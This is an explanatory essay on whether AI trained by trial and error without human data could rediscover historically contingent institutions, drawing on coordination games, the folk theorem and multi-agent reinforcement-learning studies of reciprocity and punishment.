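# Whether historically contingent human institutions can be rediscovered by learning from scratch

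## What would it mean to rediscover an institution from scratch?

In artificial intelligence, learning from scratch means learning by trial and error with no human text, demonstrations or examples in training. Programs that learned this way play Go and chess better than any person, and some researchers hope to extend the method to everything that people know. But much of what people know concerns institutions that people made, such as property, money, marriage and courts. An institution is historically contingent if it depends on past events that could have gone another way. Britain drives on the left and France on the right, for example, and a newcomer could not work out which country does which from physics experiments. Whether a system that learns from scratch could rediscover such institutions depends heavily on what "rediscover" means, and the possible meanings are easier to see with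 a small institution than a large one.

### A queue, taken apart

Suppose twenty customers want bread at once from a bakery with one baker, who can serve only one of them at a time. In many places, the customers decide the order by queuing. Philosophy by the Way (2026), a blog that follows David Fagundes's work on this point, gives four rules for queuing: form a line, don't cut, first come first served, and wait your turn. People seldom write these rules down. Fagundes's article, *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018), describes them as surprisingly complex, with exceptions, yet able to keep a queue stable without the backing of law or the state.

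The rules do not all work in the same way. The side of the door where the line forms is set by convention, a regular way of acting that each person follows because the others do, although another way would have worked. A newcomer who finds the line on the left joins it there, but would have joined it on the right just as readily. This convention needs little policing because a customer who starts a separate line on the right gains nothing.

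Cutting in is different, because the cutter does gain. Most people hold back because of how others would react. Philosophy by the Way describes reactions ranging from frowns and remarks to attempts to stop the offender and, at the extreme, a fight. Each is a sanction, a penalty or show of disapproval directed at someone who breaks a norm. A norm is a shared standard of permitted and forbidden behaviour that people uphold through such reactions. For *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) presented line-jumping scenarios to fans waiting overnight for good places on a concert floor, and found that the fans treated "first come, first served" as a norm of fair procedure.

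A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that everybody stops reacting. The line would still form on the left, but it probably would not stay in order for long. (The categories overlap. Once customers begin to glare at whoever stands on the wrong side, the convention has become a norm as well.)

Game theorists would ask whether either pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by departing from it alone. Standing on the left is an equilibrium once the others do it, whereas refraining from cutting is one only if the likely sanctions outweigh the time saved. *Cutting in Lines Social Norms in Queues* (2011) mathematically models queues in which the manager does not grant priority, and derives conditions under which customers can sustain an equilibrium by enforcing it themselves. One of its examples is a bank customer who tries to get ahead with an excuse about urgency.

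An institution is a lasting system of rules and roles. A queue is a simple example if its rules and roles (the server, the person next in turn, the last arrival) persist beyond any particular morning. Courts and marriage are institutions in the same sense, with many more parts.

Some parts of the queue look unavoidable. Any crowded counter needs some order of service, and probably some way to discourage people from ignoring it. These belong to the functional core, the features of an institution that any group facing the same problem would need in some form. The side on which the line forms belongs to the arbitrary content, the features that could have been different with no loss of function. Arbitrary features can still matter, since a customer who mistakes where the line begins may wait twenty minutes without being in it.

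It is often hard to tell whether a feature belongs to an institution's core. "First come, first served" seems to belong to the core of queuing. Professor Haslam, quoted in Pursuit's *Why we stand in queues*, offers some support for this, observing that waiting groups often organise themselves into a queue, usually because it is fair. But an emergency department treats the sickest patient first, and a shop that hands out numbered tickets keeps the order of arrival without a line. Haslam also points out that service providers encourage queuing through barriers and layout, and that customers are used to following these cues. Some of what looks like spontaneous order may therefore be habit that people brought with them.

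The queue also has a history, and its name is fairly recent. According to Mental Floss' *12 impatient facts about waiting line*, Thomas Carlyle still felt he had to explain to readers in 1837 that the bakers' shops of revolutionary France had "Queues, or Tails", and an American traveller in 1854 took similar care to describe standing "en queue" for a library. The same article connects the spread of lines with factory work, which sent crowds to the same buses and time clocks at the same hours. If that is right, the problem that queues solve also has a history. A functional core is always the core for some problem, and a village where no crowd ever gathers at the bakery doesn't need a rule for who is served first.

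### Trial and error

Most work on learning from scratch uses reinforcement learning, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, explains as a technique in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its trainer has set. In the bakery example, a programmer might put twenty simulated customers in front of a simulated counter and give each of them ten points for a loaf and minus one for every minute of waiting. At first the customers move at random, and some push forward. The learning procedure makes pushing more likely in similar situations when it gets a customer bread sooner, and less likely when it causes a jam in which nobody gets bread. After many thousands of simulated mornings, the customers have settled habits, although nobody has shown them a queue. Learning "from scratch" still always involves some human input. Here, somebody decided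 what a loaf is worth and that the counter serves one customer at a time.

Self-play is training in which an agent learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. It is attractive in a game like Go because the opponent improves whenever the learner does, and new games require only computing time. The investors Huang and Lin recall in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that when DeepMind's Go program stopped using human games and learned purely through self-play, its Elo rating, a measure of strength based on wins and losses, rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. The newer program also had a different design, so self-play may not account for the whole gain. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, notes that a later system, MuZero, began without even the rules of its games. However, the games it practised on still followed those rules, so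 its experience reflected them from the start.

Successes of this kind are part of the evidence for what AI researchers call the bitter lesson. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which use growing computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. He therefore wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Researchers still disagree about whether a system that learns from human writing follows this advice.

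One company is now trying to follow this advice fully. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on its Go programs, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in late 2025. On 27 April 2026 the company announced a first funding round of $1.1 billion, including $20 million from the British Business Bank, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It was the largest seed round in European history, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). The company says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the round, say the method involves no pre-training and no imitation. The company had no product, revenue or public roadmap at its launch, according to The Deep Dive's *Ex-DeepMind researcher raises $1.1B for AI startup with no product*. By September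 it had hired six senior people, including Wojciech Czarnecki, who, Kahn reports, worked at DeepMind on settings where several agents have to learn to cooperate or compete.

Huang and Lin name four things that a superlearner might rediscover and then surpass: language, science, mathematics and technology. They don't list law, money or manners. Language seems out of place among the four, because two civilisations that never met could be expected to agree on the value of pi but not on the word for bread.

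### Three places to learn

People who recommend "learning from experience" sometimes mean different kinds of experience, and the difference matters more for social rules than for Go.

An agent may learn in a closed simulation, a simulated world inhabited only by learning agents and containing no human records. The twenty customers above live in one. Ineffable Intelligence appears to be planning similar worlds. Huang and Lin refer to "a world built to teach it", and Fast AI Jobs lists a post at the company for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. The company has not made public how many agents those worlds will hold or how much human design will go into them.

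An agent could also live among people without reading anything they wrote. A robot might go to the real bakery every morning, get scolded when it rolls to the front of the line, and stop doing so. This too is learning from experience by trial and error, and it seems close to what Sutton now has in mind. Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, and both believe, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. Whether the robot still learns from scratch depends on how strictly one takes the phrase, because every customer it watches is an example, even though nobody gave it a file of demonstrations.

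The remaining setting is training on human text, which is how today's large language models begin. They learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of writing. Human evaluators then give feedback on their answers, sometimes, as Kahn describes it, with only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Such a model learns about queues from the complaints, jokes and etiquette columns of people who have stood in them, without ever standing in one itself. A thumbs down is also a small sanction, so this setting includes a little of the experience of living among people.

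These are easy to confuse. *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, a UK government press release on its investment in Ineffable Intelligence, describes algorithms that learn through experience, "more like humans do". But humans learn through experience among parents, neighbours and strangers who already know the rules. A child might learn to queue at a bakery, for example, where other people are already queuing. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of what a child would come up with in a closed simulation.

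### Three meanings of "rediscover"

"Rediscover" is just as ambiguous. If the simulated customers stop crowding the counter and start getting their bread in an orderly way, it is unclear whether they have rediscovered the queue.

They have rediscovered the institution if it is enough to find one that does the same job. By that standard, numbered tickets would count, and so would a daily lottery, because either one determines whom the baker serves next.

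On a more demanding reading, rediscovering an institution means arriving at the same kind of rule. The customers would have to take turns in order of arrival and punish anyone who cuts in, but they could form their line on either side and allow any exceptions they liked. Most people who saw this would readily call it a queue.

On the most demanding reading, rediscovering an institution means arriving at the exact rules that a particular society has. At one bakery, for example, the line might form on the left, a customer might be allowed to hold a place for a spouse but not for four friends, and the old man from across the road might go straight to the front because he always has. Agents would have to arrive at all of these rules to rediscover this queue. A lucky guess presumably should not count. Agents that line up on the left by chance would have done so even if the bakery's customers had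 always lined up on the right. The rules that agents arrive at must therefore depend in some way on what the customers actually do.

Rediscovering language can likewise mean three increasingly specific things: developing some means of communication, a language with words and grammar, or English. Investors who write that a machine may rediscover language can hardly mean English, but they may well mean more than a set of useful signals.

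### The thesis

One view of how much learning from scratch can recover is simple enough to set out in steps.

1. Groups that face the same problem need certain features in common, whatever their past. Where agents meet again and again, these probably include reciprocity (returning good for good and harm for harm) and some punishment of those who take advantage.
2. Agents that act on one another and learn from the results are up against the problem itself, so they can find those features unaided.
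3. Institutions also have features for which several alternatives would have served equally well. Past events settled which of them a society has, and the problem did not.
4. A closed simulation contains the problem but not those past events.
5. Therefore interaction in a closed simulation can recover the functional core, while the particular property rules, legal forms and manners of a society have to come by inheritance, that is, from those who already have them, by reading their records or by living among them.

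Someone who holds this view can accept that simulated agents will invent arbitrary rules of their own, though not ours. The view doesn't favour text over experience either, since the robot in the bakery inherits its manners just as a reader of etiquette books does. In terms of the three meanings, the thesis implies that agents learning from scratch will develop an institution that does the same job, and will develop the same kind of rule wherever only one kind solves the problem, but cannot arrive at the very same rule if they are cut off from the people who follow it.

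The argument could be wrong in several places. Step 2 fails if learning agents get stuck in a different equilibrium, such as one where the strongest customer in a bakery eats first every day and nobody gains by objecting alone. Step 3 assumes that we can sort an institution's features into core and content, but emergency departments and numbered tickets make this difficult even for queues. A rule that looks arbitrary may also serve a purpose nobody has noticed, in which case agents with the same problem might have a reason to arrive at it.

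## Why can computation alone not tell which rule a society follows?

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis included driving among his eleven examples of what he called coordination problems, along with two people rowing a boat and two people trying to find each other. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the simplest version of such a game, in which each player picks one of two options and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

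"Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, since a driver who switches alone does worse. Lewis required a coordination problem to have at least two such equilibria. He thought a single equilibrium would be more or less trivial to reach, because anyone who understood the situation and trusted the others to understand it could work out what to do. When there are two, a driver may know the physics of collisions, and know that everyone else is sensible and wants to live, and still not know which side to take. The best side for me is the one you will take, which depends on the side you expect me to take, which depends on what you think I expect of you. Lewis followed this regress through several levels. Each level needs an expectation from the level below, and the first expectation can't come from reasoning alone.

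Agents in a closed simulation settle on one rule by accident. Suppose a hundred simulated drivers choose sides at random on the first morning and 53 of them go left. Left is now slightly safer, so the learning procedure makes it more common, which makes it safer still, and before long everyone drives on the left. With different random numbers, they might all have ended up on the right. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that a population can learn to coordinate in roughly this way with very little rationality, each player responding to incomplete information about what others did before. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) applies the idea to which side of the road Europeans drive on, and treats conventions as the accumulation of many precedents. The simulated drivers can therefore find the functional core of the rule, which is that everyone should keep to the same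 side, but an early accident decides which side that is.

Human groups behave similarly when an experimenter gives them a new problem. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, reviews an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which groups of 24 to 96 people saw a picture of a face and had to name it. In each of 25 rounds, the software paired people anonymously and rewarded a pair only if both gave the same name. When anyone could be paired with anyone, one name had displaced all the others by round 24. When people were paired only with their four nearest neighbours on a ring, five different names had taken hold in separate stretches of the ring by round 10. Someone who knew the experiment's rules could have predicted that names would spread, but probably not which ones. Young calls a particular community's norms at a given time "inherently unpredictable", and notes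 that similar communities with little contact may have different norms.

### Twenty conventions

Suppose a society has twenty conventions like the driving rule. Each has two equally good settings, and knowing one convention's setting doesn't help predict another's. Agents in a closed simulation settle all twenty for themselves. They have an even chance of agreeing with the society on each, so they match ten on average. They match fifteen or more about 2 percent of the time, and all twenty with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

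Longer training does not change these odds. Let X be the society's list of settings, and let S be everything that happens in the simulation. The events that fixed X had no influence on S, so the two are statistically independent, and anything a computer derives from S is also independent of X. A guess based on a billion years of simulation is right exactly as often as a guess based on coin flips. Running the simulation 1,048,576 times gives about a 63 percent chance that at least one run matches the society exactly, but no one can tell which run it is without looking at the society.

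One glance at a road shows which side people drive on, and twenty such observations are enough to determine every rule on the list. Each observation supplies one bit, the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely options. The whole list therefore takes twenty bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of text.

That figure is a minimum, and it assumes an observer who already knows the twenty questions. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* describes a harder case, in which two vehicles approach a crossroads. In some places the driver who will arrive first goes first, in others the driver on the more important road does, and in others the driver coming from the right. Suppose a visitor sees the first car through come from the right, on the main road and slightly ahead. This fits all three rules, so the visitor can't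 tell which is in force. It may take many crossings to see one that fits only one rule, and the visitor also has to think of the right candidate rules.

Unlike the twenty coin flips, some real conventions are linked. A country that drives on the left, for example, also sends traffic clockwise round its roundabouts. Other conventions have far more than two options. Lewis counted language among his coordination problems, and if 1,024 syllables would serve equally well as the word for bread, it takes ten bits to specify which one a society uses. A vocabulary of ten thousand such words would take a hundred thousand bits, which is still a small file.

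The independence of S and X can also fail without anyone noticing. If a British programmer writes the simulation so that agents go left whenever two options look equally good, the simulated society will drive on the left like Britain, but only because the programmer supplied that bit, not because the computation discovered it.

### One pond, many bargains

Driving is an easy case in one respect, because nobody wants to break the rule. In repeated games, more arrangements survive when people are tempted to cheat and need reciprocity and sanctions to hold them back.

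Two households fish the same pond. If both fish lightly, each catches 3 fish a day. If both fish heavily, they deplete the pond and catch 1 each. If one fishes heavily while the other fishes lightly, the heavy fisher gets 4 and the light fisher gets 0. On any single day, fishing heavily is better whatever the other household does, so the only equilibrium is for both to fish heavily and catch 1 each, even though both would catch more if they both fished lightly. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Lewis distinguished from coordination problems because it has only one equilibrium.

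Now suppose the households expect to meet again, and each plans to fish lightly until the other fishes heavily, then to fish heavily ever after. A household that cheats gains one fish today and loses two on every later day. If there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another day, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so light fishing becomes an equilibrium.

The same threat can sustain a much less equal bargain. Suppose the households, North and South, both fish lightly on odd days. On even days, North fishes heavily while South still fishes lightly and catches nothing. North averages 3.5 fish a day and South 1.5, but if South broke the arrangement, it would get only 1 fish a day afterwards. If the chance of another day is at least about 77 percent, South does best to comply. The arrangement is just as stable with the households swapped, and so is one in which both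 fish heavily every day.

The general result is called the folk theorem. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold that player to. In the pond this is 1 fish a day. If the players care enough about the future, every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than this minimum is the outcome of some equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that this remains true when players must have good reason to carry out their threats, although with three or more players they needed a technical condition.

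So a learner could know everything about the pond, including that the real households practise reciprocity, and still not know whether South eats every day, because that depends on which of the many possible bargains the households happen to keep.

### Sanctions for anything

In the pond, a household could punish its neighbour only by fishing heavily. People can also fine a rule-breaker, shun him or beat him. With harsher sanctions, others can hold someone to a lower payoff, so a group can enforce a wider range of rules, including rules that leave people worse off than they would be with no arrangement at all.

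In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, the cultural evolution theorists Boyd and Richerson (1992) found that punishing free riders could sustain a substantial amount of cooperation. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* recounts that they also built a model in which punishers punish cooperators who fail to punish, and that punishment in this model could stabilise any behaviour. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* quotes a later formulation, in which a behaviour X is stable as long as being punished is worse for an individual than doing X.

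Suppose that doing X lowers a person's payoff by 2 and being punished lowers it by 5. X could be fishing lightly, throwing the first fish back, or never fishing without a hat. The condition for stability includes only how much X lowers the payoff, so any two rules that lower it by the same amount are equally stable under the same sanctions. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* mentions food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as practices that punishment can keep in place, and Young names duelling, blood feuds and foot binding.

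The weak point in the argument that punishment can sustain any rule is that someone has to do the punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors benefits everybody, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who do it. If the group also punishes these shirkers, punishing becomes worthwhile. But then somebody has to punish those who let the shirkers off, and so on without end. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish non-punishers in the way Boyd and Richerson assumed, and calls it premature to conclude that punishment can sustain any rule. That seems a fair complaint about burdensome and destructive rules, which need a great deal of enforcement. It is much weaker for a rule about hats that is easy to follow, since mild disapproval might be enough to sustain it.

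Other processes could narrow the range of likely rules. One theory holds that groups with helpful norms outcompete groups with harmful ones. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* treats this competition as necessary for the theory to explain why norms come to benefit the group. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* suggests that the evidence may better fit the explanation that people deliberately create cooperative institutions. A programmer could add rival groups to a closed simulation, and perhaps agents that can design institutions. Either addition would make ruinous rules rarer, but would not favor hats over scarves if the two are equally cheap and useless.

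### Why self-play works in Go

Programs that learned only from self-play became very good at Go despite the problem of multiple equilibria, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Zero-sum games can also have several equilibria, but it makes no difference which one a player has learned. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, placed these games of pure conflict at the opposite end of a spectrum from games of pure coordination.

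Suppose Ann and Bo trained separately. Ann plays strategy A₁, which belongs to an equilibrium (A₁, B₁), and Bo plays B₂, which belongs to another equilibrium (A₂, B₂). Write v for Ann's payoff, which Bo wants to make as small as possible. Then

v(A₁, B₁) ≥ v(A₂, B₁) ≥ v(A₂, B₂) ≥ v(A₁, B₂) ≥ v(A₁, B₁).

The first and third steps hold because Ann can't gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because Bo can't either, and Bo gains only by lowering v. Since the chain ends where it began, all four payoffs must be equal. Ann's strategy from one equilibrium can therefore be paired with Bo's from the other without loss to either, and game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. The common payoff is the value of the game. Ann's strategy guarantees her at least that value against any opponent, because an opponent's mistakes can't lower her payoff.

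Driving has no such guarantee. The British habit of driving on the left and the French habit of driving on the right each come from a good equilibrium, but a driver with one habit will crash into a driver with the other. Ann therefore needs to know which side Bo learned to drive on, though she could play Go against him without knowing anything about his upbringing.

Knowing an opponent's habits can still help a Go player exploit them. Trained programs only approximate equilibrium play, so the guarantee is also approximate. It no longer holds at all when a game has a third player or the players share an interest, as researchers found when they trained programs to play the alliance game Diplomacy with people.

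### When the game leans one way

One equilibrium often has an advantage over the others, which the argument so far has ignored. Lewis's examples include the stag hunt, which he took from Rousseau. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but it escapes if even one of them runs off after smaller game. In a version for two hunters, hunting stag is worth 4 with a partner and 0 alone, while hunting hare is always worth 3. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, but all the hunters prefer the first.

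If a fraction p of the others hunt stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare only if p is above three quarters. Learners who begin at random, with about half of them hunting stag, will get 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so they will drift towards hare. Lewis made the same kind of calculation for a person deciding whether to trust others, and took the confidence required as a measure of how hard an equilibrium is to reach. In his extreme case, a millionaire offers to share his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends ten dollars, and Lewis would not have sent his.

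Even a village that already hunts stag may eventually stop. Young and, in the same year, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied populations whose members usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make a mistake. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if, as mistakes become extremely rare, the population still spends a substantial share of its time there over the very long run. Whether an equilibrium is stochastically stable depends on how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to move the population out of each equilibrium.

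In a village of twenty hunters, each hunter goes after the wrong animal one day in ten. If the village hunts stag, five mistakes on the same day wipe out stag's advantage, which happens about once every 23 days. If the village hunts hare, it takes fifteen mistakes to make stag look as good, which happens about once in a hundred billion days. The gap widens as mistakes become rarer, so hare is the stochastically stable outcome, even though it gives each hunter a payoff of 3 instead of the 4 they would get from stag.

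In this case, a closed simulation does allow a prediction. Someone who ran it could bet on hare without having visited the village and would usually win, while someone who assumed that people settle on whatever is best for them would lose. Young notes that in two-by-two games of this kind the favoured equilibrium is the "risk-dominant" one, meaning the better choice when the others are equally likely to do either, and that it need not be the best for the group. If a lone hare hunter also came home with nothing, stag would be worth choosing once three sevenths of the others chose it, so the favoured equilibrium would also be the best one.

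This test does not determine which side people drive on in the driving game. Twenty drivers with the same error rate switch sides only when ten of them make a mistake at the same time, which happens about once every 380 years. Over a very long period they would spend half their time on each side, and the side they use today depends on their history.

Even a small bias changes this greatly. Suppose that most carters are right-handed and find one side slightly more convenient, so that it is worth choosing even when only 45 percent of the others do. It then takes nine mistakes, or roughly 46 years, for the village to leave the less convenient side, but eleven mistakes, or nearly 3,900 years, to leave the more convenient one. The village would eventually spend about 99 percent of its time on the convenient side. A rule that looks like a free choice may therefore be predictable if the simulation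 includes the bodies, tools or terrain that create the bias. This is the best reply an advocate of closed simulation has to the coin-flip calculation, which holds only for balanced conventions.

Many cases probably fall in between. Young describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six human buyers bargained with a programmed seller over how to split 17 units, and learned of the seller's earlier demands through a network. In theory, buyers should do worse as a group if some of them have very little information. The results agreed with this, as buyers' average demands were about 10 percent higher in a network where every buyer had four contacts than in one where most had a single contact. But 11 of the 13 trials settled on a norm, and the buyers' share in those ranged from 9 units to 14. An observer who knew the network's structure could predict whether buyers would tend to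 get more or less, but not which split a particular group would come to regard as normal.

The time a society takes to change equilibria also limits what anyone can predict from stochastic stability. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites Glenn Ellison's observation that random errors can take extremely long to move a population from one equilibrium to another. A large society whose members rarely make mistakes might stay at an unlikely equilibrium for its whole recorded history because it started there.

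The other concerns the mistakes. The same paper reports a theorem by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that, with suitably chosen error rates, any stable state of the underlying process can be the one selected. In the village of twenty, suppose that stag hunters slip only one day in a thousand, while hare hunters try stag more than about one day in ten because they hope for something better. The fifteen mistakes needed to leave hare are then likelier than the five needed to leave stag, and the prediction reverses. Programmers who use reinforcement learning already make a choice of this kind when they set how often their agents try something new, but they would need to observe real hunters to match their rates.

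## Do reciprocity and punishment emerge among agents that learn from scratch?

The folk theorem shows that reciprocity can sustain a cooperative bargain, but not how learners would reach one. The thesis assumes that learners can find reciprocity and punishment unaided, but the simplest kind of learner usually fails to.

The two households on the pond show why. A household that fishes lightly catches 1 fish fewer a day and brings its neighbour 3 more. Game theorists call fishing lightly cooperating and the alternative defecting. Suppose North and South both start by choosing at random each morning. Defecting then earns 2.5 fish on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so the learning procedure makes both households defect more often. Defecting earns 1 fish more however often the neighbour defects, so this continues until both defect every day.

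Cooperating can benefit a household if its neighbour reacts to it. If North's cooperation today makes South more likely to cooperate tomorrow by some amount r, North gives up 1 fish now and expects to gain 3r fish tomorrow. A patient household therefore gains by cooperating once r is above one third. But at the start both households choose at random and don't react to anything, so r is about zero, and neither gains by cooperating until the other begins to reciprocate.

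*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured how poorly independent learners cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent lost 1 point a round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, while a lone cooperator lost 3 and the defector lost nothing. Each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It could therefore have learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Yet over 50 training runs, independent learners averaged −1.98 points each per round, which means they defected almost all the time.

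The same happened in a small simulated world where two agents, one red and one blue, collected coins. An agent gained 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach. When both agents do this, each averages zero points.

### Learning about a learner

An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the world. Foerster and colleagues designed a method, LOLA, that drops this assumption. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' adjustable numbers, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected long-run reward. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

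V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner is about to take in its own learning. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent also takes into account how its conduct affects what the partner learns. If North becomes readier to return favours, South's next learning step moves towards cooperation, which brings North more fish. Reciprocating now pays North even while South is still choosing at random.

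Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent, compared with 21 percent for independent learners. In the coin world, about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) classes LOLA and a successor as a "spontaneous rediscovery" of game-theoretic strategies. This is partly fair, because nobody programmed tit-for-tat into the agents, but the designers did program in the fact that the partner learns and a formula for how it learns. The basic version also reads the partner's parameters directly. When LOLA agents had to estimate those parameters from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 percent. *COLA* (2022) points out that the formula is also wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is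 an ordinary learner.

### Partners worth reacting to

Another approach keeps the learning algorithm the same and changes the relationships between agents during training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, divided agents into random groups at the start of every training episode and made the members of each group share rewards in random proportions. Each agent had only imprecise information about who shared with whom. An agent that can't tell whether its partner shares rewards with it has a reason to watch what the partner does.

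Baker then tested the agents in a selfish game, with no reward sharing and no uncertainty. Agents with purely selfish training defected, as usual. Those with the randomised training cooperated with one another and defected more often against a permanent defector than against a permanent cooperator, so their cooperation depended partly on how the other agent behaved. When Baker trained agents with equal sharing inside each group and no uncertainty, reciprocity never appeared.

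A version with three agents, in which two played at a time while the third watched, tested for reputation. Baker kept one agent out of play until the last round, then paired it with a player that had always cooperated or always defected with others. The newcomer defected much more often against the defector, although the two had never played. In a harder test, an agent had to remember an earlier friendly partner and tell it apart from a defector. The results were inconsistent, and only agents that had also trained against older versions of themselves learned anything useful.

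These agents had no human examples to copy, but many of their training partners cooperated because Baker had given them a share in the other agent's reward. This incentive to cooperate solves the problem of the missing r.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result with much less help. They used the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster's group but added 2 points to every payoff, so mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 point and mutual defection earns 0. Each learning agent played half its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities, without being told which kind of partner it had. Over ten runs, with either of two learning algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another.

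The explanation builds on earlier work. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to influence a learning partner without access to its parameters or learning rule. The most profitable policy against a partner that adapts is extortion, which means rewarding the partner's cooperation just enough to sustain it while taking the larger share. When two extortioners meet, they push each other into cooperating.

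Weis and colleagues tested each step of this chain separately. They trained an agent only against the random strategies, and it learned to work out its partner's habits and adapt within a single game. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Then they set two extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation, although with one of the algorithms some pairs later went back to defecting.

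Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when agents instead trained only with each other, and also when they received a label identifying their partner. An agent with a label does not need to adapt to what its partner does, so the partner gains nothing by influencing it.

The designers contributed little here. The random strategies contain no human knowledge, and some happen to return cooperation for cooperation. This is probably the best evidence that agents can find reciprocity unaided, at least in two-player games with two possible moves.

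The arrangements that agents learn aren't necessarily fair. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program discovered a learning rule by trial and error, using only the experience of the agent that applied it. Two agents with this rule cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds over a series of 50 matches, and in 99.8 percent by the end. Against an independent learner, the same rule led to a lopsided result, similar to the bargain on the pond. By the final rounds, the independent learner cooperated 92.9 percent of the time and the other agent only 16.4 percent.

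The cooperation between copies is also partly due to the scoring. When two copies met in training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both rewards. Cheating a cooperative partner raises an agent's own payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the average from 3 to 2.5, so a copy had no reason to cheat another copy. This averaging was not needed for the exploitation of the independent learner.

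### Punishing one among many

When two households share the pond, one can punish the other by fishing heavily without hurting anyone else. If sixteen households shared it, fishing heavily to punish one cheat would also hurt the fourteen others, so larger groups need a penalty that they can direct at one member.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave their agents a beam for punishing each other. In one of their two simulated worlds, sixteen agents eat and replant berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so the group does best by settling on one. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. A hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts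 takes 10 points from the agent and removes it for 25 steps.

Each agent also trained a small network to predict, from a picture of the scene, whether the group would zap the agent in view. The agent doing the zapping received a bonus if its network predicted disapproval and a penalty twice as large if it didn't.

Over 20 runs, groups of these agents planted an average of more than half the field in a single colour. They also collected more reward than groups without the predicting network and the bonus, even after subtracting the reward they lost to being zapped. The number of zaps barely differed. Agents without the network and bonus also zapped one another, partly to win berries, so the gain came from a change in who got zapped and why. Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred, because the field had tipped towards blue by chance early on.

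The designers supplied a good deal:

- the beam, and the harm it does;
- a public record of every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did;
- bodies that take the colour of the last berry planted and turn grey after eating, so that a glance is enough to spot a shirker;
- a bonus for punishing in line with the group.

They also stopped the predicting network from learning after an early phase. When the network kept learning in their other world, where agents clean up pollution, the gains rose sharply and then declined. The public record mattered less than one might expect, since agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves still did better than agents with no network.

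The bonus matters most for the thesis. Vinitsky and colleagues reward every agent for joining in the punishment, which avoids the regress in which somebody must punish those who don't punish. They justify the bonus by assuming that people also have an inner motive to disapprove of whatever their group disapproves of. If so, children don't discover this motive by trial and error, and it may be unfair to expect a machine to. But then a closed simulation has to get the motive from its programmer or from a much longer process resembling evolution, and this experiment provides no evidence that such a process would produce it.

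### Reputation and the leading eight

People can also punish someone by refusing to help. Theorists study this with a simple game in which one person, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another person a larger benefit b. In a large population, the same two people rarely meet again, so tit-for-tat is of little use. The game therefore gives everyone a reputation, good or bad, that others can see.

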